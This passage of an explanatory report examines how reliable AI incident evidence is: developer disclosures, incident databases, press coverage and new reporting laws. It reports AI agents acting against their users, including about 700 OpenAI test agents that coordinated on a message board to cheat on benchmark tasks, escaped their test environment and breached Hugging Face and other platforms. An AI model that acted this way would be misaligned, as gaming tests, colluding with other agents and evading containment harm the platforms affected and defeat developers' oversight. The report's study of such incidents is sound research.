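These disclosures come from different organisations, and the institute has no model to sell, so it is hard to attribute them all to one company's marketing or one badly built sandbox. But they are not fully independent evidence, because developers train their models in similar ways and often test them on the same kinds of problem. After the Hugging Face case, developers also had more reason to search their old records and publish what they found. Several announcements close together could reflect that search rather than a sudden worsening in how agents behaved.

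Earlier in 2026, METR had collected 44 cases from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These cases are enough to show that the problem isn't confined to one developer, but a raw count can't show which developer has the worst problem. To compare Anthropic's disclosure with the institute's or OpenAI's, a reader needs to know how many runs each organisation examined and what its agents had the opportunity to do.

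In the Hugging Face case, the share of agents that joined the attack depends heavily on which runs are counted. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 700 attackers made up at most about 3.5 per cent of them. That total includes many agents that never found the message board and so never had the chance to join. Among agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined, but these agents had already spent hours among others looking for ways to cheat.

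The type of task also made a large difference. According to OpenAI, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, yet these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. A developer that gave its agents solvable tasks and short time limits could run as many tests and find hardly any trouble, even if its models behaved no better.

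## How accurate incident databases and press coverage have been

A single case like the Hugging Face intrusion can't show how often AI incidents happen or whether they are becoming more common. Incident databases hold thousands of cases that could help answer those questions, but most entries begin as news stories, so the databases repeat the press's mistakes and sometimes add new ones.

### How a story becomes an entry

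Contributors to the AI Incident Database send in links, mostly to news articles, and editors decide whether each one describes a specific event and whether the database already covers it. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors pass on articles they happen to come across rather than searching for incidents.

The database held 1,460 incidents at that point. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that editors added 148 entries between May and July, which brought the numbering to 1618.

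The OECD's monitor relies on software instead. The OECD describes the process roughly as follows:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event".
2. A small language model discards AI-related events that seem to involve no harm or danger. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
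3. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
4. Another model writes a title and summary from three articles, which the system picks by the ranking of the outlets that published them.
5. The system finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The vote in the third step counts articles, not independent sources, so three copies of one mistaken story would outvote a fourth outlet's own reporting.

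Mengesha and colleagues found 14,530 entries in the OECD's monitor in mid-2026, of which 9,218 were incidents and 5,312 were hazards. By mid-November the monitor listed about 19,051. It grew by roughly 4,500 entries in about half a year, so it adds about as many in a week or so as the AI Incident Database added in three months. Some of the difference is legitimate, because the OECD includes hazards and scans far more news, but some comes from counting the same event more than once.

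### Mistakes a reader can find

The OECD's monitor has at least three entries for the break-in at Hugging Face, so anyone counting entries would count it as three intrusions. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* covers the basic event. *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* adds a customer of another company. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* brings the total to Hugging Face and four other platforms.

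The likely reason is that the monitor gathers articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later ones will probably be recorded as a separate event. OpenAI was still disclosing new details a week after its first announcement. An incident whose details emerge slowly can therefore produce more entries than a more harmful one that is covered for only a day.

The entries also get details wrong. The second attributes the incident to "a rogue AI agent", although about 700 agents took part. The third's explanation of why the case counts as an incident lists ChatGPT as the system responsible, but the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model.

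The OECD entry on the German wiki contains another error. Its machine-written summary places the events of 2026 in "spring 2024", so an analyst who relied on it would date the secret coordination by OpenAI's agents two years too early. The cause isn't clear from the entry, but the model may have supplied the year because an article gave only the month.

These errors are a reason to use an entry to find the original sources and to take dates, names and numbers from those, but they don't give reason to doubt that the incidents happened.

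Duplicates can badly distort a count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and composite narratives (articles about a general pattern or warning instead of one event), three individual cases remained. The same process reduced the 2024 matches from eight to one.

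Human editors avoid many of these duplicates, but their entries can still be hard to count. A language model estimated that the matching entries in the AI Incident Database described two harmful conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two composite entries accounted for nearly all of the increase, one of them about OpenAI's estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

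*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a newer catalogue, began with 602 candidate records of incidents and security weaknesses involving AI agents. Removing 115 duplicates left 487. Kumar and colleagues set aside another 52 leads because they couldn't retrieve a source that supported them. Every record in the registry has a link and a word-for-word quotation, so a reader can quickly check whether the source supports the entry, though Kumar and colleagues say this doesn't prove the source was right.

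### What editors cannot find out

Some of the uncertainty arises even when editors are careful. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews the more than 750 incidents then in the database and describes the cases its editors found hardest.

News stories rarely contain enough evidence to show whether the AI caused the harm. Sometimes nobody can find out, because the system logged too little or someone destroyed the logs.

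The extent of the harm can be just as unclear. In the Netherlands, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families who received childcare benefits. Many children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues couldn't establish when the algorithm first influenced decisions or when the harm ended. An editor could reasonably record one incident or a separate one for every family, and the choice would change the total by thousands.

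Severity is hardest to judge when no individual is obviously injured. One entry concerns a report that YouTube disproportionately recommended election fraud videos to people who already doubted the result. That might damage public life without measurably harming any one viewer. People who classify such cases disagree even after several rounds of improving their instructions.

Paeth and colleagues recommend recording the uncertainty. One of the classification schemes used with the database marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential", so readers can tell established facts from experts' guesses. At the time, only 188 incidents had been classified this way. For the rest, readers had to check the articles to judge how strong the evidence was.

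### Why a rising count does not show a trend

The AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May to July 2026, 37 per cent more than the 108 Atherton reported for the three months to January. The increase could simply be due to contributors sending in more links or editors working through a backlog.

The record has also understated the number of incidents. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes a dip in reports for 2022 to a limitation in data collection, not a real fall in incidents. Someone who didn't know this might think that AI had become safer in 2022 and then dangerous again when ChatGPT arrived.

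Delays make incident counts for the most recent months especially unreliable. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three databases into one set of 9,001 incidents. Where both dates were known, the date in the database came a median of 117 days after the harm began, and for a quarter of incidents the gap was more than 485 days. Suppose that 100 incidents began every month and all of them eventually reached a database with delays like these. A chart by starting date would show only about 50 for the month that ended four months ago and fewer for each month since, so incidents would seem to be declining when their rate had not changed.

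The delay also depends on the type of incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average delay of 170 days for self-driving cars, but a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021. A recent chart will therefore be almost up to date for deepfakes but months behind for self-driving cars.

The database's totals for past years change as late entries arrive. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) charts these totals with a note that past years may still be revised. Two newspapers can therefore print different totals for the same year without either having made a mistake.

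Public attention also affects which incidents get covered. Chen and colleagues, three business students who analysed the database's articles for a course project, found that coverage of robots was prominent from 2015 to 2018 and then declined, while coverage of self-driving cars kept growing. In 2023, much of the attention shifted to generative AI. Robots may have become safer after 2018, but journalists could also have lost interest in them. Trends also depend on the choice of comparison. The OECD notes that incidents in its monitor have attracted more media attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

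Neither figure accounts for how much people use AI. Mengesha and colleagues tried to do so for chatbots and self-harm in the United States.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations in which users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm | about 4 million | about 12 million |
| Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | about 2.4 million | about 4 million |
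| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful responses rose by about two thirds, while the chance of getting one in any given conversation nearly halved. A journalist could accurately write a headline saying either that chatbots were doing more harm or that they had become safer to talk to.

These are rough estimates. Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT and assumed that other companies' chatbots and users behaved similarly. After allowing for the uncertainty, they put the probability that use was rising while harm per conversation fell at only 59 per cent. They could still infer more than they could have from a count of news stories, because they had some information about use.

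### What news-based records leave out

An incident has to pass through six steps to appear in a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell somebody who will publish it. The database must then find the published account and accept it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the losses at each step multiply. If, hypothetically, 70 per cent of the remaining incidents passed each step, only about 12 per cent of all incidents would appear in the database.

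Some incidents reach the press and incident databases much more easily than others. A chatbot that shocks an English-speaking user can be in the news the same day. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring system that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where little is published in English. No individual may be able to prove the harm or afford to sue, and the lender may replace the system before anybody notices the pattern. The lack of a database entry for that kind of harm is therefore very weak evidence that it didn't occur.

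Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare a news-based record, the AI Incident Database, with compulsory reports. California requires companies that test such cars on public roads to report any collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the database for January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month.

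The monthly totals hardly moved together. Their correlation was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for a two-month delay in press coverage raised it only to 0.199. Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion", using each record separately. The two records agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with the 9.7 per cent expected by chance.

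Someone who used the number of newsworthy crashes to judge whether collisions were rising or falling would have done barely better than by guessing. The database's entries could still be accurate, since a compulsory reporting system picks up minor collisions that no newspaper would cover, and the database includes incidents outside California. Sean McGregor, a co-author of the paper, started the AI Incident Database, so the finding goes against at least one author's interest.

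The choice of sources can also change how harmful AI appears. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 38 per cent of all records involved actual harm, compared with only five of the 285 records that came from researchers' demonstrations or reports of security weaknesses. Among records in which a generative AI agent had acted, 24 per cent involved actual harm, but this share rose to 40 per cent when Kumar and colleagues left out the ten websites that had supplied the most records.

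News-based records also tend to lack the company's side. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found only 48 with a report that editors had tagged as a response. The number of articles per incident ranged from 1 to 58, but this measures how much attention an incident attracted, not how good the evidence is.

Companies rarely report AI incidents in their securities filings. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator and found that the company had reported the incident there in under 2 per cent of cases. These filings exist to warn investors, so a firm may have disclosed an incident somewhere else, and the sample excludes private companies. Even so, readers shouldn't treat an incident's absence from a company's annual report as evidence that it didn't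 happen.

### Where exaggeration enters a news story

Overstatement in science and technology news, often blamed on journalists, may already be in the material they receive. Sumner and colleagues (2014) tested this in health research in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. They compared each of 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the scientific paper it described and with the resulting news stories, 668 in all. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

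| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the press release did | News stories that contained it when the press release did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims of cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from research on animals | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration of their own, as the last column shows, but a news story was far more likely to overstate the research if the university's press office had done so first. Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated press releases attracted more coverage, so the universities may have gained nothing by exaggerating.

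The study was observational, so its findings may have other explanations. For example, a scientist who exaggerated to the press office might also have exaggerated to reporters over the telephone. The study is also an imperfect guide to AI incidents. Sumner and colleagues could compare every story with a published paper, but the first account of an AI incident is often a company's statement or a victim's post, with no more reliable source to check it against. Universities usually want their research to sound important, while a company whose product has failed may want the event to sound minor. Reporters who follow the company's statement closely could understate the harm.

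Comparing a story with its source can also expose mistakes that have nothing to do with a press office. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post that said "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, The Guardian ran an article with "study finds" in its headline. A reader who opened the source could have seen that it was an informal blog post rather than a study. The mistake made the claim seem better supported than it was, but it didn't make the claim false.

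### The missing error rate

Nobody appears to have published a measure of how many reported AI incidents later turned out to be false or badly overstated. In the existing studies, Kumar and colleagues checked whether each record had a source, and Mengesha and colleagues checked whether entries matched a definition and referred to separate events. A staged incident with good press coverage could pass both checks.

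Counting denials wouldn't show how accurate incident reports are either. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,705 database entries, each represented by one news article, to classify how organisations respond to incidents. One of its categories is "avoidance and denial", and it says denial can prolong harm. That is true when the incident is real, but denying a false report corrects it, and one article is often not enough to tell whether the report was false.

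A study of the error rate would have to use reports as they first appeared, because outlets and databases may later correct their pages, leaving no sign of the original mistake. Researchers could select 400 reports at random from those at least a year old, so that obscure cases had the same chance of selection as famous ones. They would divide each report into separate claims about the event, the AI's part in it, how independently the AI acted, and the harm. They would also decide in advance what counted as confirming or overturning a claim.

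Two investigators would then look into each case. They would ask the company and the victim for records, look for court files and contact anyone else who might hold logs, such as a hosting provider. Neither would see the other's verdict. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, a second reviewer checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so the check was weaker than two independent judgements.

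Many cases would stay unresolved, and the researchers would also need to publish how many. Suppose they confirmed 240 of the 400 reports, overturned 20 and couldn't settle the other 140. The share of false reports would then be between 5 per cent, if every unresolved report were true, and 40 per cent, if every one were false. Counting only the 260 settled cases would give about 8 per cent, but that could be too low, because cases with good records are easier to settle and may also be more accurate.

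Checking a sample of incidents drawn from the news would measure only false alarms. To measure how often people wrongly dismiss or overlook real incidents, researchers would need a second sample from other sources. They could take harms established in court or through compulsory reports, then check whether the press covered them and whether the company at first denied them. Comparing two news-based databases wouldn't be enough, because both would miss any incident that no journalist heard about.

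### What the new reporting laws will add

Several laws now require companies to report some incidents to the authorities. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the laws' definitions. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most capable models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the New York law's deadline and starting date.

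| Law | What a company must report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from unauthorised access to its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same events as in California | 72 hours |
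| EU AI Act, for systems it classes as high-risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |

The EU also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. An amendment has postponed the EU's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 in some cases and August 2028 in others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

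Many of the incidents that reach the news would fall outside the American definitions. In the PocketOS deletion, a small firm lost about a day of business and nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face intrusion caused no deaths or injuries either. It could qualify in California only under the deception clause, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. That clause applies only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and did not happen in an evaluation designed to produce it. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents' behaviour met those conditions.

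The public will see very little of what companies do report, because neither the American laws nor the EU's require anyone to publish the reports. Starting in 2027, California's emergency services office must produce a yearly summary of combined, anonymized information, so readers probably won't be able to look up a particular incident. In the German wiki case, the European Commission wouldn't even say when OpenAI had sent its report.

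If an incident is missing from the public record, a reader can't conclude that the company failed to report it or that the authorities investigated it and found nothing. Investigators will still be able to use the reports to compare a company's private account with its public one. Such a comparison led to a criminal case over Cruise's false report to the road safety regulator.

The new laws are also unlikely to produce a reliable rate of harm, because they require reports of AI incidents but not of how much the systems are used. Researchers could calculate a rate for self-driving cars in California because they could see both the collisions and the miles driven, which companies had to report.

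Companies also can't report incidents they don't notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automatic monitoring reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. A company that makes it hard for customers to complain could therefore have fewer incidents to report than a more careful rival.
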